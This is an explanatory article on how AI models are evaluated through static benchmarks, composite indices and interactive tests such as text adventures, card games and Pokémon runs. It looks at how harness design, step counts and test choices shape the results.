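# Testing AI models with games and open-ended agent tasks, compared with standard benchmark scores

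## What standard scores and interactive tests report

People who build AI models or choose between them compare them by test scores. Most familiar scores for large language models (the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take in text and produce text) come from static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The model answers each one once, and the answer is checked against an answer key or by an automatic test. In an interactive test, the model's actions change what it sees next, as in a game of chess or a long computer task.

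A developer usually announces a new model with a headline score, which may come from a single benchmark or from a composite index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Other people then have the same model play chess, poker or Pokémon, or give it a loosely specified office project, and publish the results. To compare a game result with a headline score, readers need to know something about how testers arrive at each.

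### A question with an answer key

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a good example of a static benchmark, in which a model's answer to one question doesn't change the next. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe its 2,500 public questions, which span more than a hundred subjects, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. In one sample question, the model has to say how many paired tendons a small oval bone in the tail muscles of hummingbirds supports. The model writes out some reasoning and a final answer. A second language model compares that answer with the one on file and accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal for a fraction.

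Contributors tried each candidate question on leading models before submitting it, and only questions the models got wrong went forward. More than 70,000 logged attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for human reviewers, who narrowed them down much further. The low scores at launch were therefore partly due to selection, as the consortium acknowledges. It also says that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

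Answer keys can contain errors. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an error rate of 43% for the lower three tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now scores models on only 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark, because seven leading models solved the other 30 on all five attempts. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* notes that it can be hard to know whether a model is solving a problem or remembering an answer from its training data.

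### One turn of a game

A language model on its own cannot play a game. It answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. Something else has to show it the board, collect its move, carry the move out and come back with the new board. That something is the harness: the software around the model that supplies its observations, tools, memory and permitted actions. A model running in such a loop, in which it observes, acts and observes again, is an agent. (Some people call the harness a scaffold. Others keep "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. The broad sense of "harness", everything that isn't the model, is the convenient one for testing.)

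Game Reasoning Arena's *Prompting System*, part of the manual for an open-source library of game-based tests, describes how the game program prepares a readable text version of the board, a list of the legal moves and a prompt in ordinary language for the player whose turn it is. In noughts and crosses, for example, with the squares numbered 0 to 8 from top left to bottom right, a model playing crosses might hold the centre (square 4) while its opponent has a nought in the top-left corner (square 0). If the model replies with 2, the top-right corner, the harness extracts the number, checks that the move is legal and passes it to the game engine, which places the cross.

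The model now threatens to complete a diagonal, and a competent opponent blocks it at square 6. But the block gives the opponent two noughts in the left-hand column, so on its next turn the model has to defend square 3. Had it chosen another square a move earlier, it would be looking at a different board with a different problem on it. (For noughts and crosses one could still write out every possible position and make a key. For chess, or for a day's work on a computer, nobody can.)

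Designers set up even this small loop in different ways. Kaggle, the Google-owned competition site, advises people who write harnesses for its games to include the rules, the current state, the move history, the model's side and the required answer format in the prompt, but to leave out the legal moves. If the model attempts an illegal move, the harness prompts it again with a note on what went wrong. Game Arena is the public platform on which Google DeepMind and Kaggle pit models against each other. Its documentation allows for a list of legal moves and for a board shown as text or a picture.

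These details can decide games. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) attributes 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Game Arena chess competition to illegal moves. Someone who reads only the win-loss record would probably mistake those losses for failures of strategy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the general point that a test of an agent measures the harness and the model together.

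Interactive tests are also marked differently. In Anthropic's example, an agent that says it has booked a flight is marked on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Testers can also measure how the agent reached the result. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of small puzzle games in which the model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so the model can reason between them without penalty. The foundation then scores action efficiency, meaning how few actions the model needs to solve a level compared with people who played the same level. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (ARC Prize, 2025) describes this as something static benchmarks cannot offer, which seems right for a benchmark like HLE, where each question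 takes one answer.

### Two composite indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with an awkward fact about benchmarks, which is that hardly any two models have taken the same ones. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current version. From all the available scores at once, a statistical fit estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that

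expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch gives an example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of about 145. On ARC-AGI, an earlier, static puzzle set from the ARC Prize Foundation with a slope of 0.21, a model's score should rise from 25% to 72% as its index value rises from 140 to 150. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, the same increase should raise the score only from 39% to 59%. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes sharply between models near that level, but does little to distinguish among models far above it or among models far below it.

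Epoch AI's index values are meaningful only when compared between models. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It reports that when the index launched, a five-point difference corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete, in human working time. Each estimate has a 90% credible interval, and a model's value can shift slightly when other models' results are added because Epoch refits all the estimates together.

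As of September 2026, the fit covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Many are question sets such as GPQA Diamond and HLE, but the list also has agent tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0, OSWorld, The Agent Company) and some games, including BALROG, a suite of computer games, and EBR-bench. Epoch built EBR-bench on the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, and it tests whether a model can learn from experience, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The list includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3. Epoch also leaves Elo-style ratings, such as Game Arena's chess ratings, out of the index because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. These ratings are estimated from wins and losses, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their next game.

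The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler arithmetic. The firm runs the models itself on nine evaluations and takes a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these contents for version 5.0.1, in use in late 2026:

| Evaluation | Weight | What the model does | Agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produces files for a step in a simulated business project, in up to 500 turns | Yes |
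| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carries out workflows across simulated office apps, in up to 50 turns | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers from long documents in a single reply | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes the code of a real open-source project, in up to 500 turns | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Completes computing jobs through typed commands, in up to 500 steps | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carries out research workflows through typed commands, in up to 1,000 steps | Yes |
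| CritPt (hard subset) | 10% | Gives a number, formula or short program as its answer | No |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answers factual questions, with a penalty for wrong guesses | No |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answers 1,000 revised HLE questions without tools | No |

Agent tasks make up 60% of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced this "shift toward agentic workloads" in June, with version 4.1. The index includes an Elo-style rating for AA-Briefcase, which the firm converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating of 1,000 earns a quarter of the 15 points available.

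The two indices differ in which scores they use as well as in their arithmetic. When Epoch has several scores for a model on one benchmark, for instance from different amounts of reasoning effort, it keeps the highest, so its index is closer to the best the model has managed. Artificial Analysis aims for identical conditions, which brings its index closer to how a model performs in a standard set-up. A model that needs careful set-up could do better on Epoch's list for that reason alone.

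An average also doesn't show how a model scored in each area. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, in a snapshot from November 2. Raschka calculates that the model scored 40.6 on knowledge work and 13.0 on science. Another model could also reach 26 by doing well on science and poorly on knowledge work. Raschka also warns against comparing totals from different versions of the index, since a change may come from the tests as much as from the models.

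### Where the two kinds of test overlap

It is more useful to separate short tasks with fixed answers from long tasks whose course depends on what the model does than to separate "standard" tests from "agentic" ones. Agent tasks make up more than half of a leading index, so those two categories now overlap. Including a game also doesn't necessarily make a test interactive. Each of Epoch's chess puzzles is one position with a known best move, so the set has more in common with the hummingbird question than with a game of chess.

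That contrast is a matter of degree, and AA-Briefcase falls between the two kinds of test. Its projects run over several simulated weeks, and within a task the model may take hundreds of turns, opening files and running code. But the model does each task in a separate run, without its own earlier submissions, and for later weeks it may receive a standard set of work files that every model gets. This keeps the comparison fair and the tasks independent. A mistake in week one therefore doesn't carry over to week three, whereas a model that loses its queen early in a chess game has to play on without it.

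### Games before language models

Researchers have long used games to test machine intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind later developed programs to play Atari video games, Go (AlphaGo) and *StarCraft II* (AlphaStar). Engineers built or trained these programs for the games they played. Kelly (2026) notes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that a modern chess engine such as Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second. Its code generates only legal moves, and its wins show that the method works for chess. A general language model relies on what it learned from its training text, has to track the position through a harness, and can get the rules wrong, so it will usually play worse. When Google launched Game Arena in August 2025, it wrote that the specialised programs would beat every leading model "without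 a doubt". But the same language model also writes code and answers questions on unrelated subjects, so its play might be evidence of how it plans and adapts elsewhere. The strength of that evidence is debatable, since a model may have read a great deal about chess and very little about the next problem it meets.

If Epoch's formula held exactly, a game would add very little to the indices. Any game scored from 0 to 1 would be one more benchmark with its own difficulty and slope, and one could calculate every model's expected result before anyone played. A game adds information when a model's result is far from the expected one and repeat tests show the same gap. For example, a model might answer expert questions well but fail to work out unfamiliar rules, or start a long task well but fail to recover from an early mistake. A game may reveal such differences between models, or it may only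 reproduce the index ranking with more noise.

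## Choosing a game or task that can test the claim

Whether a game adds anything to an index depends partly on the choice of game, and the right choice depends on the claim being tested. Claims that a model plans well, learns on the job, or works unattended for hours need different tests. A single game can test planning if a good move depends on what happens several moves later. Testing whether a model learns on the job takes several attempts at the same task, because playing the first game well doesn't show that the model learns. Testing unattended work requires a long run in which nobody steps in when something goes wrong.

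Before building a test, it helps to imagine a model that lacks the claimed ability and work out how it would score. If it could score as well as a model that has the ability, by remembering a walkthrough or guessing repeatedly, the test needs changing.

### What a single question leaves out

A static question usually supplies everything the model needs, so the model never has to decide what to find out. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, tested that decision with 46 situation puzzles, which are short, odd stories with a hidden explanation. The model had 20 rounds in which to put yes-or-no questions to a judge or propose an answer. Without any questions, all six models scored 0%. With the 20 rounds, the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 30.4%. (The comparison somewhat flatters the questions, since a model with 20 rounds can also submit several answers and hear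 which are wrong.)

Each question or move takes time or money in most real tasks, so the number a model uses also matters. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 474 small games in which the model queries a hidden structure, such as a tree or a network, and decides when it knows enough to answer. Claude 4.5 solved 73.6% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74.2%, but in the games they solved, Claude took 12.9 turns on average and Gemini took 6.8. A limit of eight turns would probably have separated the two models despite their similar success rates. In one variant, the model received a false answer to its second query and a correction one turn later. This lowered success much more than adding irrelevant text did.

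Recovering from one's own mistakes is even harder, and NetHack, an old dungeon game in which death ends the run, is a severe test of it. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, likes the game because a model can explain its dangers well and then fail to apply that knowledge. The player also has to keep track of a changing state, including what it carries, where it has been, and which doors it has opened.

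Card games add hidden information. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 new two-player betting games and measured what each demands of a player. In one, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight and may peek at an opposing card at a 50% risk of paying a chip. The gap between the strongest and weakest of twelve models depended a good deal on the game. It was 1.8 chips a game in the third of the games where the best move depends least on later play, and 5.0 chips in the third where it depends most. Some of that difference probably comes from higher stakes, because the gap on the eight hardest games was 1.7 times the gap on the full set but fell to 1.35 times once the researchers put all the payoffs on one scale.

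Working with other players is also a separate skill. In *Benchmarking Language Agents on Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Game Worlds*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) put teams of identical models into alem, a survival world with crafting, trading and combat. The 13 models averaged only about 6% of the maximum reward. GPT-5.4 did well on the basic tasks but much worse on those that needed coordination, so a solo test would have overstated its ability as a teammate.

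The table pairs each demand with a family of tasks that tests it fairly directly, though most families test several demands at once. The Remote Labor Index, in the last row, tests agents on paid freelance projects from 23 job categories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

| Demand | Family | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with everything in view | Board games | Chess | Models have read a great deal about it |
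| Seeking information | Question puzzles | Situation puzzles | The judge is a model and can answer wrongly |
| Acting on hidden information | Card games | GENSTRAT | Luck of the deal, so it takes many games |
| Persuading people and spotting liars | Social deduction | Werewolf | The result depends on who else is playing |
| Keeping track of a changing state | Text adventures | TextQuests | Walkthroughs are online |
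| Recovering from errors | Long video games | NetHack | Runs are long, so testers have few of them |
| Coordinating with others | Shared worlds, such as Minecraft | alem | It is hard to say which player caused a failure |
| Spending a limited budget over time | Business simulations | Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business | The final balance mixes many skills |
| Finishing a loosely specified job | Office work | Remote Labor Index | Somebody has to judge the quality |

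### Choices that change the result

Famous games come with human records, strong opponents and readers who know what a good result looks like, but models have also been trained on decades of commentary about them. A newly generated game rules out a memorised solution while still letting a model use general card sense, which is what Shadarevian and colleagues want to measure. A private game can also rule out a memorised solution, and do so cheaply. In April 2026, one hobbyist wrote a ten-room dungeon in which the player has to find a crank handle and use it to turn a rotating room. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports the first solution, but it also explains where to find the handle, so later models may have been trained on part of the answer. A private game also has no scores from anyone else to compare with.

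The choice between text and images can badly mislead people about why a model failed. Suppose a model plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, from screenshots, and pushes a box into a corner where it gets stuck. It may have planned badly, or it may have seen the box one square to the left of where it was and made a plan that would have worked if the box had been there. Someone who has only the score will probably call this weak planning. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a suitable control, in which the model gets the same positions once as screenshots and once as structured text, with the same instructions and budget. If the model does much better with text, misreading the screenshots is a large part of the problem.

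*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) scores 13 models separately on reading the screen and on strategy. One model ranked last at reading the screen but sixth at strategy. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.34, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The paper says this confirms that the abilities are largely independent, but 13 models are too few to support that conclusion, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.75. Poor screen reading also doesn't explain every failure. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.7 noticed what the keys did in one puzzle game but never combined their effects into a plan.

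Text descriptions also have a drawback, because whoever writes them has already picked out the objects that matter. Screenshots are the right input for testing a claim that a model can operate ordinary software by looking at the screen.

A real-time game keeps running while the model works out its answer, so unlike a turn-based game, it also tests how fast the model and its servers respond. This is useful for testing a claim about controlling a robot. For a claim about planning, response speed mostly adds noise, so the harness should pause the game between moves if it can.

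Fixed goals are easier to score than open ones. *AgentOdyssey* (2026), which generates text-game worlds, gives agents separate rewards for quests, side quests, exploring, crafting and defeating enemies. When GPT-5 kept its full history, it earned 3 for quests, 1 for defeating enemies and 16 across all five rewards. When it worked from summaries, it earned 2, 8 and 21. Full history did better on quests but worse in total, so which memory method ranks higher depends on the weights the tester chose. An open goal suits a claim about what a model does when nobody tells it what to aim for. In that case the separate rewards are more informative than their sum.

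The number of runs needed depends on the claim. GPT-6 Astra won at NetHack in September 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns and with a harness it had built itself. That shows such a system can win, but three attempts are far too few to estimate how often it would. Many short runs are better for testing a claim about reliability. BALROG, the suite of computer games on Epoch's list, runs each task between 5 and 25 times with different random seeds, according to Epoch AI's *BALROG*. But short runs can't show whether a model loses track of what it is doing after several hours.

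The tester also has to decide what to limit. A turn limit favours models that think for a long time before each move, while a spending limit favours cheap models. Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* counts achievements within a turn limit. Its author considered not counting "examine" commands towards the limit, since stronger models use them more, but decided against it because this is part of why those models get further. A later round, in *Updated LLM Benchmark (Gemini 3 Flash)*, instead gave each model $0.15 to spend on nine games.

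Finally, the task should be neither so easy nor so hard that all models score about the same. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models win this card game more than 90% of the time at its easiest setting and at most 20% of the time at its hardest. A game with adjustable difficulty stays useful for longer, provided that win rates are always reported with the difficulty setting.

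### TextQuests

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) combines these choices in a test built from 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s, including *Zork I* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The player reads a description of a place and types a command. A game can take a person more than 30 hours.

At each turn the model sees the complete history of the session, writes a brief line of reasoning and gives one command. The researchers gave it no notepad, map or other outside tool because earlier demonstrations, such as Claude and Gemini playing Pokémon, relied on pathfinding programs and external notes, which made it hard to tell how much the model itself had done. Each model plays every game twice, once with Infocom's official hint booklets in its prompt and once without, for up to 500 steps.

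The researchers don't use the games' own points, which often reward exploration more than progress. (*The Witness* has as many as 30 endings.) They marked checkpoints that a player must pass to finish each game. A model's progress in a game is the highest percentage of checkpoints it reaches at any time, and its score is the average over the 25 games. These are some of the first results, from August 2025:

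| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 0 |

No model finished a single game without hints, even though the models had probably read walkthroughs of some of these games in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini, in the bottom two rows, perform equally well without hints, but Gemini scores 28 points higher with them, perhaps because it was much better at finding the relevant line in a long booklet and applying it to its situation. The first column of figures is therefore the one to use for judging whether a model can explore, and the second for judging whether it can follow a manual.

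In the *Wishbringer* logs, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse directions that were still in their history. In the *Zork I* logs, models misremembered which room they had dropped a matchbook in. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls such failures "largely invisible in static benchmarks", and a single question probably wouldn't expose them.

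Two design choices limit what TextQuests scores can show. First, the harness saves the game after every step, and the model can return to any earlier point. This raised progress by more than 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but it also lets the model undo mistakes, so TextQuests is a weak test of how well a model copes with their consequences. Second, runs stop at 500 steps. Phan and colleagues call the gains from 800 steps minimal, and GPT-5's gain was small (37.8% to 41.2% without hints). But GPT-5 mini rose from 15.9% to 21.1%, an increase of about a third.

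The Center for AI Safety runs new models itself for its AI Dashboard, whose text index now averages five tests, including text adventures. Gemini 3 Pro led that index in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 came second, but the average doesn't show how far either model got in the adventures. The August 2025 scores are for models that are now several generations old. The NetHack win suggests that current models are much better at long text games, at least with a good harness.

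### A test of learning from experience

Suppose a developer claims that its model can learn a new task from experience. Chess and *Zork* aren't new, so the tester generates or writes a new card game. The model gets the complete rules at the start, because otherwise its scores might rise merely from finding out what the cards do. The game ends with a point total. It is in text and waits for each move, because the claim isn't about vision or speed.

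*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduces Epoch AI's test, in which a model plays the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. By default, a run has eight practice playthroughs and two scored ones. When the history grows long, the harness replaces it with a summary so that the run can continue, a step called compaction. Epoch AI encourages the model to take notes, which are its only way to retain specific information through compaction.

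Comparing the first playthrough with the last is tempting, but the last deal may simply have been an easy one. It is better to set aside some deals for the end and have two copies of the model play them, one with the notes from its practice and one that has never seen the game:

gain = score with practice notes − score of a fresh copy on the same deals

The tester averages the gain over several independent runs. If the gain has a standard deviation of 20 points across runs, 16 runs give a standard error of 20/√16 = 5 points, and an average gain of less than about 10 points would be hard to tell from luck. A third copy, given equally long notes from a different game, would show whether the benefit comes from what the model learned about this game or from general advice such as "read each card twice". The fresh copy should score somewhere in the middle of the range, to leave room for improvement.

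The tester should also write down in advance what result would count against the claim. Here it would be an average gain close to zero, over enough runs to detect a useful gain. A single run that the model happened to win at the end wouldn't outweigh that result.

### Are games too closed?

Many people doubt that skill at games has much to do with real work. A game has fixed rules, a small set of moves and a definite end, while an office project has a client who changes their mind, a spreadsheet with wrong figures and no agreed end. A model could be excellent at games and poor at office projects.

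The usual reply is that a closed world makes failures easier to diagnose. CrucibleBench's *Old Worlds for New Agents* describes a text world with 12 rooms, 14 items and 7 types of command, whose characters remember how the model has treated them. If the model tries to use something that doesn't exist, the program detects it. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to win the trust of a guard captain. It found a signet ring, returned it and had the captain's recommendation by turn 14 of 50. The recorded trust score explains why the captain gave it. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) argues similarly that dialogue games have formal rules for success, so testers can repeat the test exactly and don't need reference answers. When an agent fails at an office project, by contrast, it can be hard to tell whether it lost track of a file, misunderstood the client or ran out of budget.

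This is a good reason to test with games, but it doesn't show that the results carry over to work. Fan and colleagues have some evidence on that. They rewrote their abstract puzzles as stories, turning the points in a network into patients who might have infected one another, without changing the correct solution. This change and two others (adding irrelevant text and leaving in history from another game) lowered success moderately but consistently. If a new story around the same puzzle can lower a model's success, moving from a puzzle to a real hospital could lower it more.

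So a claim about office work needs to be tested on office work. Games are most useful before that test, as a quick check for a missing skill, and after it, to find out which skill was missing. Testers can rely more on games for claims about planning or learning in general, but should use several with different rules and settings.

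## Deciding how much help the model gets

The tester has to decide how much of the game the model must handle alone. The harness, the software that connects the model to the game, may just send screenshots and press the buttons the model chooses. It may also read the screen for the model, keep a map and work out routes, which leaves the model with little more than choosing where to go. A model can be reported to have finished Pokémon with either set-up, even though it does much less in the second.

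The Pokémon runs are the best-documented case. *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue* are nearly identical Game Boy games in which the player explores towns and caves, collects creatures and uses them in turn-based battles. Testers run the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console on a computer, so the harness can read the game's memory as well as the screen and can tell the model exactly where its character is.

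### The layers of a harness

These are the common layers, roughly from the least help to the most:

| What the model gets | Weakness it covers | What a win then no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and buttons only | None | Nothing is lost |
| Text from the game's memory | Misreading words, numbers and places | That the model can read the screen |
| Marked walkable tiles | Taking walls for paths | That it can tell floor from obstacle by looking |
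| A map of explored areas | Forgetting what is off screen | That it can keep track of a layout |
| Route-finding | Getting lost on the way to a known place | That it can find a way through a maze |
| Notes | Losing facts when the history gets too long | That it can remember without a written record |
| A second model as critic | Repeating a plan that has failed | That it notices its own mistakes |
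| Code execution | Slow or unreliable reasoning, one step at a time | That it can do the same work in its head |

Reading the screen was the first obstacle. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored very well on real-world vision benchmarks but struggled to use the Game Boy's raw pixels, so its harness took the text from the game's memory. *Research Notes*, an anonymous experimenter's account from April 2025, describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 playing *Red* in nearly the same harness, which coloured impassable tiles red and open ones cyan. Even with this help, the models typically walked to the bed or a plant in the opening bedroom, confidently but wrongly locating the stairs there, and often wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding them.

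A line of text naming the current town also mattered, because without it the models made up a location and acted on it. Even when given the line, they sometimes argued that it must be wrong, and stopped only when the prompt instructed them to trust it absolutely.

Maps help models if the harness draws them. When the experimenter had the models draw their own maps in text, the results were often nonsense and probably did more harm than good. The harness for Gemini's public run filled in a map as the model explored and gave it to the model as text. Its developer argues in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) that this isn't cheating, because people build mental maps as they play and current models can't. That may be a good reason to supply the map, but a win with it isn't evidence that the model can keep track of a layout.

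Route-finding tools also differ a lot. Claude's tool walked the character to any reachable tile on the screen. Gemini's tool was a second copy of Gemini that planned paths by simulating a search algorithm in its reasoning. It could plan across a whole map that the model had already explored. Gemini still did the reasoning, but a person decided that it needed a separate copy for finding routes.

A model that keeps notes has to know what is worth writing down. The experimenter let the models label places on the map, and had to instruct them firmly to label each door they went through. A wrong label could distract a model for hundreds of actions. A critic can also mislead the model. The critic in Gemini's harness reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggested what to do next, using what Gemini remembered of the game from training. In *Research Notes*, the critic helped overall but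 sometimes picked up a false belief from the main model and repeated it.

Code execution lets the model build some of these layers itself, which is an ability in its own right, but the attempt can fail badly. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from August 2025, when Gemini was playing *Pokémon Yellow Legacy* and kept overshooting its target in a menu. Gemini wrote a tool to work the menu, deleted the old one and left itself a note to trust the new tool's output. But it called the new tool in a format the harness couldn't execute, and stayed stuck for 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours.

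### Three models, three harnesses

Anthropic showed off Claude's progress in *Pokémon Red* in February 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master*. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran a public stream of the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed a small part of the game in about 35,000 actions, whereas an earlier Claude model had failed to leave the starting location.

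Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, then started a similar stream of *Blue* with Gemini 2.5 Pro. By mid-April, Gemini was nearly twice as far into the game as Claude, after about 68,000 actions compared with Claude's 215,000. A Google product lead publicised the result but noted that the harness was different. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compared the two harnesses. Both had screen overlays, data from the game's memory, notes and a critic, but Gemini also had more detailed labels and a text map, while Claude arguably had the better navigation tool. The post concluded that nobody could say which model was better. When asked why Gemini was doing so well, Zhang said he thought it had a better framework.

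Gemini finished *Blue* in May 2025, after 106,505 steps and 813 hours. Zhang kept changing the harness during the run. He added a helper for the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles, and once told Gemini that it had to speak to a certain character twice to get a key. He then ran the game again without intervening, and Gemini finished in about 406 hours. The improved harness probably accounts for much of the faster finish, but Google had also updated the model, and two runs are too few to rule out luck.

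In August 2025 GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3. The headline of TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* said that Claude, Gemini and o3 "aren't even close". GPT-5's harness supplied the character's location and tile colours as text, and the model kept a notepad and built its own map. In late 2025 its successor, GPT-5.1, finished the longer *Pokémon Crystal* in 9,454 steps and 108 hours. Gemini 3 Pro took about 424 hours to finish *Crystal*, again in a different harness.

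Claude's harness stayed comparatively simple, and Claude kept getting stuck. For months, every new version stopped at the same two places, a criminal gang's hideout and a gym whose entrance was blocked by a tree that the player has to cut down. Claude Opus 4.5 got past both in late 2025. It reached Silph Co., an office building, in 29,000 steps, then spent more than 50,000 steps inside. The key it needed was lying on the floor, but it had decided that objects on the floor were worthless. The next big obstacle was the Cinnabar Mansion, where switches open and close barriers. Opus 4.5 needed 112,000 steps because it couldn't work out which switch did what.

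In the Victory Road cave, the player pushes boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.5 apparently couldn't see the switches. Opus 4.6, which started the game again from the beginning, reached the cave in about 30,000 steps and stayed there for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. Viewers disagreed about why it got no further. Some thought it couldn't see the switches. Others had watched it notice an odd-looking tile, suggest it might be a switch and then dismiss it as decoration, which would make this a failure of reasoning. Giving Opus 4.6 the same rooms as text could have helped show which explanation was right.

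Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Red* in May 2026. For this run, Hershey had added tools for zooming in on part of the screen and for saving screenshots to look at later. The model could also queue longer sequences of buttons and press A several times in a row to get through dialogue. Hershey had also removed some help since the stream began, including the critic and much of the general advice in the prompt. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in, so the model's better vision is the most likely reason it won. But nobody seems to have run Opus 4.6 in the new harness. Luck also played a part, because none of Opus 4.7's creatures could learn Dig, a move that earlier Claude models had used to escape from caves, resetting half-solved puzzles each time.

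About two months earlier, Gemini had finished *Blue* in a harness much closer to Claude's, without the map or the specialist helpers. It could still write Python programs to plan its routes.

### Why the step counts don't compare

For the Claude stream, a step is roughly one reply from the model. To walk a character down a corridor of twelve tiles, a model that may press one button per reply needs twelve steps, while a model that may queue six needs two. Opus 4.7's longer sequences lowered its step count in this way, but one viewer suspected that it pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

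Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) point out in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that "steps", "actions" and "turns" have no shared definitions across the Pokémon runs. GPT-5's 6,470 steps and Gemini's 106,505 may therefore be in different units. To compare them, a reader would also need to know whether each total includes calls to a route-finder or a critic.

Hours are no better, since they depend on how fast the company's servers respond, and all three streams paused the game while the model was thinking. Counting button presses, as Karten, Zhang and colleagues do, at least measures every harness in the same unit. But it ignores how much the model thinks, so a model that reasons for ten minutes before each press looks very efficient.

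### What happens when only the harness changes

The streams changed the model, the harness and sometimes the game at the same time. Measuring how much the harness matters requires testing the same model with and without the help. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) did this with 13 models, all now old, and six games: *Super Mario Bros.*, *Tetris*, *Sokoban*, *Candy Crush*, *2048* and the courtroom story *Ace Attorney*. One module turned the picture into text, such as a list of box and wall positions. Another supplied recent moves and lessons from earlier mistakes. The share of runs that failed to beat random play was 40% without the modules and 13.3% with them.

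The two modules did quite different things. The scores below are averages of three runs, and higher is better:

| Game and model | No modules | Text board | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban*, o4-mini | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| *Sokoban*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| *Sokoban*, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *2048*, o4-mini | 97.6 | 117.0 | 115.1 | 120.6 |
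| *2048*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 117.4 | 118.0 | 117.3 |
| *2048*, Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 73.7 | 98.1 | 106.0 |

On *Sokoban*, the text board accounted for nearly all of the improvement, which suggests that o4-mini and Gemini could plan better than their screenshot scores indicated. It also widened the spread of scores, since Llama still scored zero. The help narrowed the spread on *2048*, where Llama gained the most and Gemini gained nothing, though Llama still ended only slightly above the random-play score of 100.4.
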